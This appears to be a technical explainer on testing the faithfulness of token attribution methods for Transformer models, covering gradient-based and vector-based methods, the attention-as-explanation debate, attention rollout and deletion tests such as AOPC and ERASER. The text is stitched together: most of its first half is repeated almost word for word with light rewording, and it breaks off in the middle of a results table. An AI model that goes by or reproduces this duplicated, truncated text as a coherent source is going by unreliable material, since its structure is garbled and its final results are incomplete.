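# Faithfulness tests for vector-based explanations of Transformer models, and how those explanations compare with gradient-based ones

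## Token attribution and the two families of methods

Token attribution techniques explain a single output of a language model by scoring how much each input token (a word or piece of a word) contributed to it. Suppose a film review classifier reads "The plot is thin but the acting is superb" and predicts "positive". A reasonable-looking attribution might give "superb" a score of 0.7, "thin" −0.4 and the other words scores near zero. Software usually displays these scores as a heat map over the text.

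Developers use these maps to check what a model has learned. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, describe sentiment classifiers that mostly ignore the rest of a review if it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". A good heat map would reveal this, but the maps depend heavily on the method. In an example from the same paper, four common methods are used to explain one prediction by BERT, the Transformer model used in most of the early experiments. One method ranks "eastwood" as the most important token, two rank it as the least important, and the fourth ranks it in between. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that every method rests on assumptions, such as what it means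 for a word to be absent.

Two families of token attribution methods matter most for Transformers. Gradient-based methods take the derivative of the model's output with respect to its input. Vector-based methods split the model's internal vectors into one part per input token and follow those parts through the network. Since 2022, several groups have reported that vector-based methods are more faithful.

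Perturbation methods instead change the input and measure the effect on the output. Occlusion removes one token at a time, LIME fits a simple linear model to the outputs for many randomly masked copies of the text, and SHAP averages a token's effect over many subsets of the other tokens. *DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023), a paper on a vector-based method, left these methods out of its comparisons as inefficient and unreliable.

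### Faithful or merely plausible

An attribution can look right and still misdescribe the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning that produced the prediction. Earlier work had often conflated the two. Their example is a judge who sees a model's forecast of reoffending and an explanation for it. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may trust the forecast for reasons unrelated to how the model made it, which they think could be the worst case.

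People therefore cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because the better-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, but the highlights would not reflect how the model reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want faithfulness tests to exclude human judgement. They also want the tests to exclude human-provided correct labels, because a method should explain a model's mistakes as well as its successes.

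They also think it is more useful to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs, than to seek a yes-or-no verdict. Any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so a determined critic will always find a counterexample. Heat maps also rely on the assumption that each part of the input contributes independently of the others. This assumption fails even for a phrase like "not bad", where the effect of each word depends on the other.

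### What happens inside a Transformer layer

A Transformer first looks up an embedding for each token, a vector of several hundred numbers (768 in BERT-base, the smaller of BERT's two original sizes). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in BERT-base, and each layer updates the vector at every position. We write $x_i$ for the vector at position $i$ as it enters a layer.

The attention mechanism comes first, and it is the only place where information moves between positions. For each pair of positions the model computes an attention weight $\alpha_{i,j}$, which says how much position $i$ draws on position $j$. The weights for a given $i$ are positive and add up to 1. The model also turns each $x_j$ into a value vector, which holds the content that position $j$ has to offer. The attention output at position $i$ is the weighted sum of these value vectors after one more matrix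 multiplication. If $f(x_j)$ stands for the value vector after that multiplication, then

$$\text{attention output}_i = \sum_j \alpha_{i,j}\, f(x_j).$$

A layer runs several such computations in parallel, called heads, and adds up their results.

Next, a residual connection adds the original $x_i$ back to the attention output, so the result contains both old and new content. Layer normalization then subtracts the mean of the resulting vector's components, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Attention, the residual connection, and layer normalization together make up the attention block. A feed-forward network then transforms each position's vector separately, using two matrices with a non-linear function between them. A second residual connection and, in BERT, a second layer normalization complete the layer.

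For classification, BERT adds a token called CLS to the front of the text. The classification head reads only the final vector at that position and turns it into one logit, or raw score, per class. Attribution for such a classifier therefore involves both how much of each word reached the CLS vector and how the head used it. Models that generate text work similarly, except that they read the vector at the last position and compute one logit for every possible next token.

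### Gradient-based methods

Let $f$ be the logit or probability of the class in question, and let $e_i$ be the embedding of token $i$. The gradient

$$g_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial e_i}$$

is a vector with one number for each component of the embedding. Each number says how fast the output would change if that component moved slightly. The simplest method, gradient norm, uses the length of this vector, $\lVert g_i \rVert_2$, as the token's score.

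Gradient norm measures sensitivity, which differs from contribution. In a linear model the contribution of a feature is its coefficient times its value, and gradient×input copies that rule by multiplying the gradient and the embedding component by component:

$$g_i \odot e_i.$$

For a linear model without a constant term, the products of gradient and input add up exactly to the output. A deep network is not linear, and the gradient at a single point can be very misleading. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1-x)$, which rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so both the gradient and gradient × input give the input a score of zero, even though moving it from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

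Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input $b$, which stands for missing information, to the real input $e$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (e_i - b_i) \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(b + t\,(e-b)\big)}{\partial e_i}\, dt.$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, the full change in the output. The scores over all components of all tokens always sum to $f(e) - f(b)$, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. The drawback is that the scores can depend on the choice of baseline, which for text could be a vector of zeros, the average embedding or the embedding of a mask token. In practice, programs replace the integral with an average over a limited number of steps, often 100.

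All three methods start with a vector for each token, but a heat map needs a single number per token. Three common ways to reduce the vector to a number are to take its L2 norm (its length), average the absolute values of its components, or add up the components. The table applies these reductions to made-up gradient×input vectors with two components.

| Token | Components | Signed sum | L2 norm | Mean of absolute values |
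| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| superb | 0.5, −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.3 |
| thin | −0.5, 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.51 | 0.3 |
| plot | 0.5, −0.5 | 0.0 | 0.71 | 0.5 |

Only the sum separates evidence for the positive class ("superb") from evidence against it ("thin"). The other two reductions discard the sign and score the two words equally. They rank "plot" highest, although its components cancel out and it has no net effect in this calculation. They also lose completeness, which holds for sums but not for lengths. Gradient norm has no meaningful sign because it does not use the embedding's value.

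Papers differ on this choice, often without much comment. Bastings and colleagues use the signed sum for gradient×input. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) uses the L2 norm and the mean of absolute values, and *GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) uses the L2 norm. The choice matters when a test deletes the top-ranked words. Deleting "thin" should make the review look more positive, so an unsigned method that ranks it near the top will do badly on a test that scores methods by how far the positive probability drops. A poor result for "gradient×input" may therefore be partly due to the L2 norm.

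*A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) compared gradient, perturbation and simplification methods on three tasks and three network designs. Gradient-based methods performed best overall, which is a good reason for their having become the standard baseline.

### The vector-based idea

Vector-based methods start from the observation that much of a Transformer consists of addition. If every vector is a sum, one can try to keep track of which input token supplied each term. In the notation of the DecompX paper, the goal is to write the vector at position $i$ as

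$$x_i = \sum_k x_{i \leftarrow k},$$

where $x_{i \leftarrow k}$ is the part of it that comes from input token $k$. Before the first layer this is trivial, because each embedding comes entirely from its own token. Matrix multiplication preserves the split, since multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each part and adding. Residual connections preserve it too.

Applying a feed-forward network to each part of an input separately and adding the results does not generally give the network's output for the whole input. For example, the function $\max(0, x)$ returns 1 for an input of 1. If that input is the sum of 2 and −1, applying the function to each part gives 2 and 0, which add up to 2. There is no single correct way to divide the actual output between the two parts, so a method must either adopt a rule for dividing it or leave the feed-forward network out.

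Even an exact split treats the attention weights as fixed numbers, although they depend on every token in the text. It shows where the terms of a sum came from, which may not match what would happen if someone removed a token and the weights changed. Gradients account for a token's effect on the attention weights, but only for very small changes, so neither family directly measures the effect of deleting a token.

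### Why attention weights are not enough

Before researchers used this decomposition, many read off the attention weights, which look like importance scores. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this practice in *Attention is not Explanation*, mainly on recurrent networks with a single attention layer on top. Recurrent networks are an older design that reads text word by word. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction.

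Neither held reliably. The rank correlation between attention and gradients averaged 0.37 on IMDB film reviews, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and about 0.1 on a task of sorting newsgroup posts into hockey and baseball. In one negative review the model attended to "waste", but Jain and Wallace found other weights, centred on "was", that produced essentially the same prediction. Shuffling the weights at random changed that prediction by a median of only 0.006. There were exceptions, such as a model that detected diabetes in hospital records. Changing its attention did change the output, probably because a few words were enough to identify the diagnosis.

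Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that attention weights cannot be swapped at will, because the model learns them together with its other parts. They objected that Jain and Wallace had found their alternative weights by random shuffling or by an automated search run separately for each text, which does not show that any trained model would use them. They added that attention may offer *an* explanation without being the only one. For a fairer test, they trained entire models to copy the original's predictions while attending to different words. They succeeded, and conceded that this should worry anyone looking for a single true explanation of a prediction.

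The rivals' weights were less useful, however. Wiegreffe and Pinter took a simple classifier that sees each word without its context and made it use another model's attention weights. On IMDB it reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy, at most 1) of 0.905 with the original model's weights and 0.700 with a rival's. On a set of anaemia records the two did equally well. So the original weights do carry information about which words matter, which counters the idea that they are arbitrary but does much less to show that they are faithful. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, reached a similar view from separate experiments. They found that attention is a noisy predictor of importance, and that rankings based on gradients sometimes predict the effect of changing the weights better than rankings based on the weights' sizes.

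Researchers still use attention weights as explanations. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) presents attention over the sentences of a legal case as a useful explanation, and checks it by removing the sentences with the highest scores. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), by contrast, calls attention weights a routing signal that does not directly indicate what information a model uses. It studies models that produce a word despite an instruction not to. In the hardest cases, average attention to the forbidden word in the instruction was 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it complied, too small a difference to distinguish the two outcomes.

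### From weights to vectors

A more specific objection to attention weights applies to Transformers, and it led to the vector-based methods. The attention output is a sum of terms $\alpha_{i,j} f(x_j)$, so the length of each term depends on the vector $f(x_j)$ as well as the weight $\alpha_{i,j}$. A weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.1 gives a term of length 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 2 gives one of length 0.2. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore proposed measuring the length of the whole term, $\lVert \alpha_{i,j} f(x_j) \rVert$.

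This explained a puzzling result about BERT. Many of its heads put very large weights on SEP, a token that only marks the end of a passage, yet earlier researchers had found that changing those weights hardly affected BERT's predictions. On 992 passages from Wikipedia, Kobayashi and colleagues found that larger weights on SEP tended to go with shorter vectors (rank correlation −0.69). BERT attends strongly to SEP when there is no information to collect, and the short vector keeps SEP's contribution small. For ordinary words, weight and vector length were almost uncorrelated (−0.06). More common words also had shorter vectors, but the attention weights showed no such pattern.

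A year later, the same group extended the calculation to the whole attention block in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021). They showed that layer normalization can also be split among the inputs if each part is normalized with the standard deviation of the complete vector. The output of the attention block is then an exact sum of one vector per input position, plus a constant.

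They used the sum to measure how much of a position's new vector comes from other positions and how much from its own old vector. The table gives the average share from other positions in BERT-base for each choice of what the calculation includes.

| What the calculation includes | Share from other positions |
| --- | --- |
| Attention weights only | 97.1% |
| Weights and vector lengths | 85.2% |
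| Weights, with the residual connection assumed to count for half | 48.6% |
| Vector lengths, with the actual residual connection | 22.3% |
| The whole attention block | 18.8% |

A word's own vector contributes more to a layer's output for that word than its context does, mainly because the residual connection carries a much larger vector than the attention mechanism produces. Attention weights alone would give the opposite impression, that each layer almost completely replaces a word with its context. The word's own vector also dominated in RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, where the context's share for the whole block was 16.2%. I would put more weight on this gap between attention weights and actual contributions than on anything in the 2019 debate, because it comes from the model's own arithmetic and needs no outside standard of importance.

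## Token attribution and the two families of methods

Token attribution methods explain a single output of a language model by scoring how much each input token (a word or piece of a word) contributed to it. Suppose a classifier of film reviews reads "The plot is thin but the acting is superb" and predicts "positive". A plausible attribution might give "superb" 0.7, "thin" −0.4 and the other words values near zero. Software usually displays these scores as a heat map over the text.

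Developers use these maps to check what a model has learned. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, describe sentiment classifiers that mostly ignore a review once it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". A good heat map would reveal this, but the maps depend heavily on the method. The same paper gives an example in which four common methods are applied to one prediction by BERT, the Transformer model used in most of the early experiments. The word "eastwood" is the most important token under one method, the least important under two others, and somewhere in the middle under the fourth. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that every method depends on assumptions about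 matters such as what it means for a word to be absent.

Two families of token attribution methods matter most for Transformers, the network design used in nearly all current language models. Gradient-based methods take the derivative of the output with respect to the input. Vector-based methods split the model's internal vectors into one part per input token and follow those parts through the network. Since 2022, several groups have reported that vector-based methods are more faithful.

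Perturbation methods change the input and measure how the output changes. Occlusion removes one token at a time, LIME fits a simple linear model to the outputs for many randomly masked copies of the text, and SHAP averages a token's effect over many subsets of the other tokens. *DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz et al., 2023), a paper on one vector-based method, excludes perturbation methods from its comparisons as inefficient and unreliable.

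### Faithful or merely plausible

An attribution can look right and still misdescribe the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning that produced the prediction. Earlier work had often conflated the two. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's forecast of reoffending along with an explanation of it. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may trust the forecast for reasons that played no part in producing it. Jacovi and Goldberg think this could be the worst case.

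People therefore cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because the more plausible-looking maps would accompany the correct answers, yet no map would reflect how the model reached its answer. So they want faithfulness tests to exclude human judgement. They also want to exclude human-provided correct labels, because a method should explain a model's mistakes as well as its successes.

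They also think researchers should ask how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs, instead of seeking a yes-or-no verdict. Any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so a determined critic will always find a case where it is unfaithful. Heat maps rely on the assumption that each part of the input contributes independently of the others. This assumption fails even for a phrase as simple as "not bad", where the effect of each word depends on the other.

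### What happens inside a Transformer layer

A Transformer first looks up an embedding for each token, which is a vector of numbers (768 in BERT-base). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (12 in BERT-base), and each layer updates the vector at every position. We write $x_i$ for the vector at position $i$ as it enters a layer.

The attention mechanism comes first, and it is the only place where information moves between positions. For each pair of positions the model computes an attention weight $\alpha_{i,j}$, which sets how much position $i$ draws on position $j$. The weights for a given $i$ are positive and add up to 1. The model also turns each $x_j$ into a value vector, which holds the content that position $j$ has to offer. The attention output at position $i$ is the weighted sum of these value vectors after one more matrix multiplication. If $f(x_j)$ stands for the value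 vector after that multiplication, then

$$\text{attention output}_i = \sum_j \alpha_{i,j}\, f(x_j).$$

A layer runs several such computations, known as heads, in parallel and adds up their results.

Next, a residual connection adds the original $x_i$ back to the attention output. Layer normalization then subtracts the mean of the resulting vector's components, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Attention, the residual connection, and layer normalization together make up the attention block. A feed-forward network then transforms each position's vector separately, using two matrices with a non-linear function between them. A second residual connection and, in BERT, a second layer normalization complete the layer.

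For classification, BERT puts an extra token, named CLS, at the front of the text. The classification head reads only the final vector at that position and turns it into one logit, or raw score, per class. Attribution therefore involves both how much of each word reached the CLS vector and how the head used it. Models that generate text work similarly, except that they read the vector at the last position and compute one logit for every possible next token.

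### Gradient-based methods

Let $F$ be the logit or probability of the class in question, and let $e_i$ be the embedding of token $i$. The gradient

$$g_i = \frac{\partial F}{\partial e_i}$$

is a vector with one number for each component of the embedding. Each number gives the rate at which the output would change if that component moved slightly. The simplest method, gradient norm, uses the length of this vector, $\lVert g_i \rVert_2$, as the token's score.

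Gradient norm measures sensitivity, which differs from contribution. In a linear model the contribution of a feature is its coefficient times its value, and gradient×input copies that rule by multiplying the gradient and the embedding component by component:

$$g_i \odot e_i.$$

For a linear model without a constant term, the products add up exactly to the output. A deep network is far from linear, and its gradient at a single point can be badly misleading. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give the one-variable example $F(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1-x)$. This function rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so both methods give the input a score of zero, even though moving it from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

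Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input $b$, which stands for missing information, to the real input $e$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (e_i - b_i) \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(b + t\,(e-b)\big)}{\partial e_i}\, dt.$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, the full change in the output. The scores over all components of all tokens always sum to $F(e) - F(b)$, a property known as completeness. The drawback is that the scores can change with the choice of baseline, which for text could be a vector of zeros, the average embedding or the embedding of a mask token. In practice, programs replace the integral with an average over a limited number of steps, often 100.

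All three methods start with a vector for each token, which must be reduced to a single number for a heat map. Researchers commonly take the L2 norm (the ordinary length of the vector), the mean of the absolute values, or the plain sum of the components. The table applies these reductions to made-up gradient×input vectors with two components.

| Token | Components | Signed sum | L2 norm | Mean of absolute values |
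| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| superb | 0.5, −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.3 |
| thin | −0.5, 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.51 | 0.3 |
| plot | 0.5, −0.5 | 0.0 | 0.71 | 0.5 |

Only the sum separates evidence for the positive class ("superb") from evidence against it ("thin"). The L2 norm and the mean of absolute values discard the sign, so they score the two words equally. They also rank "plot" highest, although its components cancel out and it has no net effect in this calculation. Neither preserves completeness, which holds only for the sum.

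Papers differ on this choice, often without much comment. Bastings and colleagues use the signed sum for gradient×input. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) uses the L2 norm and the mean of absolute values, and *GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) uses the L2 norm. The difference matters when the scores are tested by deleting the top-ranked words. Deleting "thin" should make the review look more positive, so an unsigned method that ranks it near the top will do badly on a test that rewards drops in the positive probability. When "gradient×input" does badly in a comparison, the L2 norm may be partly responsible.

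Gradient methods became the standard for comparison because they performed well. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) compared gradient, perturbation and simplification methods on three tasks and three network architectures, and found the gradient-based ones best overall.

### The vector-based idea

Vector-based methods start from the observation that much of a Transformer consists of addition. If every vector is a sum, one can try to keep track of which input token supplied each term. In the notation of Modarressi and colleagues, the goal is to write the vector at position $i$ as

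$$x_i = \sum_k x_{i \leftarrow k},$$

where $x_{i \leftarrow k}$ is the part of it that comes from input token $k$. Before the first layer this is trivial, because each embedding comes entirely from its own token. Matrix multiplication preserves the split, since multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each part and adding. Residual connections preserve it too.

The feed-forward network's output generally can't be found by processing each part of the input separately and adding the results. For example, suppose an input of 1 is the sum of two parts, 2 and −1. The function $\max(0, x)$ returns 1 for the whole input, but it returns 2 and 0 for the parts, which add up to 2. There is no single correct way to divide the real output between the two parts, so a method must either adopt a rule for dividing it or leave the feed-forward network out.

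Even an exact split treats the attention weights as fixed numbers, although they depend on every token in the text. It shows which token each term of a sum came from, which may differ from the effect of removing that token, because removal would also change the weights. Gradients account for a token's effect on the attention weights, but only for very small changes, so neither family directly measures the effect of deletion.

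### Why attention weights are not enough

Before this decomposition, many researchers used attention weights as explanations because they already look like importance scores. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this practice, mainly on recurrent networks (an older design that reads text word by word) with a single attention layer on top. They reasoned that if the weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction.

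Jain and Wallace found that attention weights did not reliably agree with gradients, and that changing the weights did not reliably change the prediction. On IMDB film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and gradients averaged 0.37, where 1 would be perfect agreement. On a task of sorting newsgroup posts into hockey and baseball, it was about 0.1. In one negative review the model attended to "waste", but other weights, centred on "was", produced essentially the same prediction. Shuffling the weights at random changed that prediction by a median of only 0.006. There were exceptions, such as a model that detected diabetes in hospital records. Changing its attention weights did change its output, probably because a few words were enough to indicate the diagnosis.

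Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that attention weights cannot be swapped at will, because the model learned them together with its other parameters. Jain and Wallace had produced their alternative weights by random shuffling or by an automated search run separately for each text, which does not show that any trained model would use them. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that attention may offer *an* explanation without being the only one. For a fairer test, they trained entire models to copy the original's predictions while attending to different words. This worked, and they conceded that it should worry anyone looking for one true account of a prediction.

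However, the rivals' weights were less useful. Wiegreffe and Pinter took a simple classifier that sees each word without its context and forced it to weight the words as another model had. On IMDB, it reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy, at most 1) of 0.905 with the original model's weights and 0.700 with a rival's. On a set of anaemia records, the two sets of weights did equally well. So the original weights carry information about which words matter, and the reply shows that they are not arbitrary. It does much less to show that they are faithful. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, reached a similar view from separate experiments. They found that attention is a noisy predictor of importance, and that in many cases gradient-based rankings predict the effect of the weights better than the sizes of the weights do.

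Researchers still use attention weights as explanations. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) presents attention over the sentences of a legal case as a useful explanation, and checks it by removing the sentences with the highest scores. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), by contrast, describes attention weights as a routing signal that does not directly indicate what information a model uses. It studies models that produce a word despite an instruction not to. In the hardest cases, average attention to the forbidden word in the instruction was 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it complied, too small a difference to distinguish the two outcomes.

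### From weights to vectors

A more specific objection to attention weights applies to Transformers and motivates the vector-based methods. The attention output is a sum of terms $\alpha_{i,j} f(x_j)$, so the size of each term depends on the vector as well as the weight. A weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.1 adds a term of length 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 2 adds one of length 0.2. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) therefore proposed measuring the length of the whole term, $\lVert \alpha_{i,j} f(x_j) \rVert$.

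Many of BERT's heads put very large weights on SEP, a token that only separates passages, yet earlier researchers had found that changing those weights hardly affected BERT's predictions. Vector length helps explain why. On 992 sequences from Wikipedia, Kobayashi and colleagues found that SEP's vectors tended to be shorter where its attention weights were larger, with a rank correlation of −0.69. This fits the idea that putting weight on SEP lets a head do almost nothing, because the short vector adds little to the head's output. For ordinary words the correlation was close to zero (−0.06). More common words also had shorter vectors, while attention weights showed no such pattern with word frequency.

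A year later, the same group extended the calculation to the whole attention block in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021). They showed that layer normalization can also be split among the inputs if each part is divided by the standard deviation of the complete vector. The output of the attention block is then an exact sum of one vector per input position, plus a constant.

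They used the sum to measure how much of a position's new vector comes from other positions and how much from its own old vector. The table gives the average share from other positions in BERT-base, depending on what the calculation includes.

| What the calculation includes | Share from other positions |
| --- | --- |
| Attention weights only | 97.1% |
| Weights and vector lengths | 85.2% |
| Weights, plus a fixed half share for the residual connection | 48.6% |
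| Vector lengths and the actual residual connection | 22.3% |
| The whole attention block | 18.8% |

In each layer, a word's own vector outweighs its context, mainly because the residual connection carries a much larger vector than the attention mechanism produces. Attention weights alone would suggest that the layer almost completely replaces the word with its context. The result held for RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, where the context's share for the whole block was 16.2%. This is probably stronger evidence against reading the weights alone than anything in the 2019 debate, because it comes from the model's own computations and needs no outside standard of importance. However, these scores are limited because lengths are never negative, so they have no sign, like the L2 norm of a gradient.

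### Rollout: from one layer to the whole model

All of this describes a single layer. After the first layer, the vector at a word's position already contains bits of other words, so a score in the tenth layer refers to a mixture. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced attention rollout to trace the mixture back to the input. For each layer they average the attention weights over the heads into a matrix $W$, then mix it half and half with the identity matrix $I$ to account for the residual connection:

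$$A = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I.$$

Rollout multiplies these matrices together, from the last layer down to the first. Take a model with two layers and two tokens. Suppose that in the second layer position 1 puts a weight of 0.2 on itself and 0.8 on position 2, and that the adjusted matrices are

$$A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.2 \\ 0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}.$$

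Their product is

$$A_2 A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.52 & 0.48 \\ 0.24 & 0.76 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The top row gives the scores for the final vector at position 1: 0.52 for token 1 and 0.48 for token 2. The 0.48 is the sum of the contributions from two paths. Token 2 can reach position 1 in the first layer and stay there (0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12), or stay at position 2 and cross over in the second layer (0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36). The last layer's raw weights would give token 2 a score of 0.8.

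Abnar and Zuidema tried this on a small six-layer Transformer that predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They compared the scores with the effect of blanking out each word in turn. In the last layer, raw attention had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with that effect, and rollout had 0.71. The gain was much smaller on a sentiment classifier, where the correlation with gradients was 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout. They warned that the method rests on many simplifying assumptions.

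One of those assumptions is the equal split between attention and the residual connection, but the 2021 measurements put the share from other positions nearer a fifth than a half. Better scores for each layer can correct that. Rollout has a deeper problem. It reduces every part of a vector to a single number before the next layer begins, so it can't account for a large part that points in a direction the next layer's matrices shrink to almost nothing. Two of the methods from 2022, GlobEnc and ALTI, kept rollout and used better scores for each layer, while DecompX carries the vectors themselves through to the classification head.

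## Deletion tests and how they are scored

Nobody knows the true token scores for a trained Transformer, so researchers check attribution methods indirectly. If a word has a high score because the model relied on it, hiding the word should change the output. A deletion test applies this idea to a whole dataset:

1. Run the model on a text and record the probability of the class it predicts.
2. Score every token with the attribution method and rank the tokens from highest to lowest.
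3. Mask the top-ranked tokens, a few at first and then more, and run the model again each time.
4. Record how far the probability of the original class has fallen at each step.
5. Average the drops over the steps, and then over all the texts.

The method with the largest average drop ranks highest. The masking is cumulative because several words can support the same prediction. Modarressi and colleagues give the example "The movie was great and amusing". Removing either "great" or "amusing" alone may not change the prediction, so a test that removes one word at a time could miss the importance of both, while masking them together reveals it.

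### From images to text

Samek, Binder and colleagues developed the procedure for image classifiers in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015). They divided each image into 9-by-9-pixel squares, ranked the squares by their heat-map scores, and replaced them with random pixels, starting with the most relevant. After 100 steps they had replaced 15.7% of the image. They used random pixels because they counted a region as relevant only if arbitrary new content would lower the classifier's score.

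Plotting the class score against the number of replaced squares gives a falling curve. A good ranking makes it fall early, which leaves a large area between the curve and its starting height. Samek and colleagues named their measure the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f\big(x^{(0)}\big) - f\big(x^{(k)}\big) \right\rangle.$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ replacements, $L$ is the number of steps, and the angle brackets stand for an average over images. The $k=0$ term is always zero but still counts in the divisor.

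Damage anywhere in an image can lower the score, so Samek and colleagues also replaced squares in random order as a baseline. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did best on all three of their image collections. It passes the class score backward through the network and divides it among the inputs of each layer. Heat maps based on the size of the gradient did worse than random order on one collection. Samek and colleagues attributed this to images unlike those in the classifier's training data.

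### A worked example

Suppose a sentiment classifier gives "a truly great film" a positive probability of 0.96. One attribution method ranks the words "great", "truly", "film", "a", and another ranks them "film", "great", "truly", "a". The table gives made-up probabilities as a researcher masks words from the top of each ranking and then from the bottom.

| Words masked | "great" first, from the top | "film" first, from the top | "great" first, from the bottom | "film" first, from the bottom |
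| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Mean drop over the four steps | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.135 | 0.2325 |

When words are deleted from the top, the first ranking produces drops of 0.36, 0.44, 0.46 and 0.46, with a mean of 0.43. The second ranking starts with "film", which has little effect, and averages 0.33. When words are deleted from the bottom, a smaller drop is better, because the lowest-ranked words should hardly matter. The first ranking again scores better, with 0.135 against 0.2325.

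When the top-ranked words are masked first, almost all of the difference between the two rankings comes from the first step. They are 0.34 apart after one word and 0.06 apart after two. From the third word on, both have masked the same words and their results are identical, so a test that starts at 75% masking could not distinguish them.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, brought the procedure into a standard benchmark for text. ERASER consists of seven datasets in which people have marked the passages that support each answer. Its two faithfulness measures compare the model's probability for its predicted class, $m(x)$, with the probability after a change to the text. If $r$ is the set of selected tokens, then

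$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r).$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop after removing the selected tokens, and higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop after keeping only those tokens, and lower is better. A selection can do well on one and badly on the other. In "The movie was great and amusing", the word "great" may be sufficient for a positive prediction, but removing it leaves "amusing" to support the same prediction.

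These definitions require a chosen set of tokens, but most attribution methods give every token a score. DeYoung and colleagues therefore select the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn and average the results. They also call these averages AOPC, following Samek and colleagues. The table below gives their results for a classifier of film reviews. The last column shows how well each method's ranking agreed with the passages people had marked.

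| Scores from | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Agreement with people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.417 |
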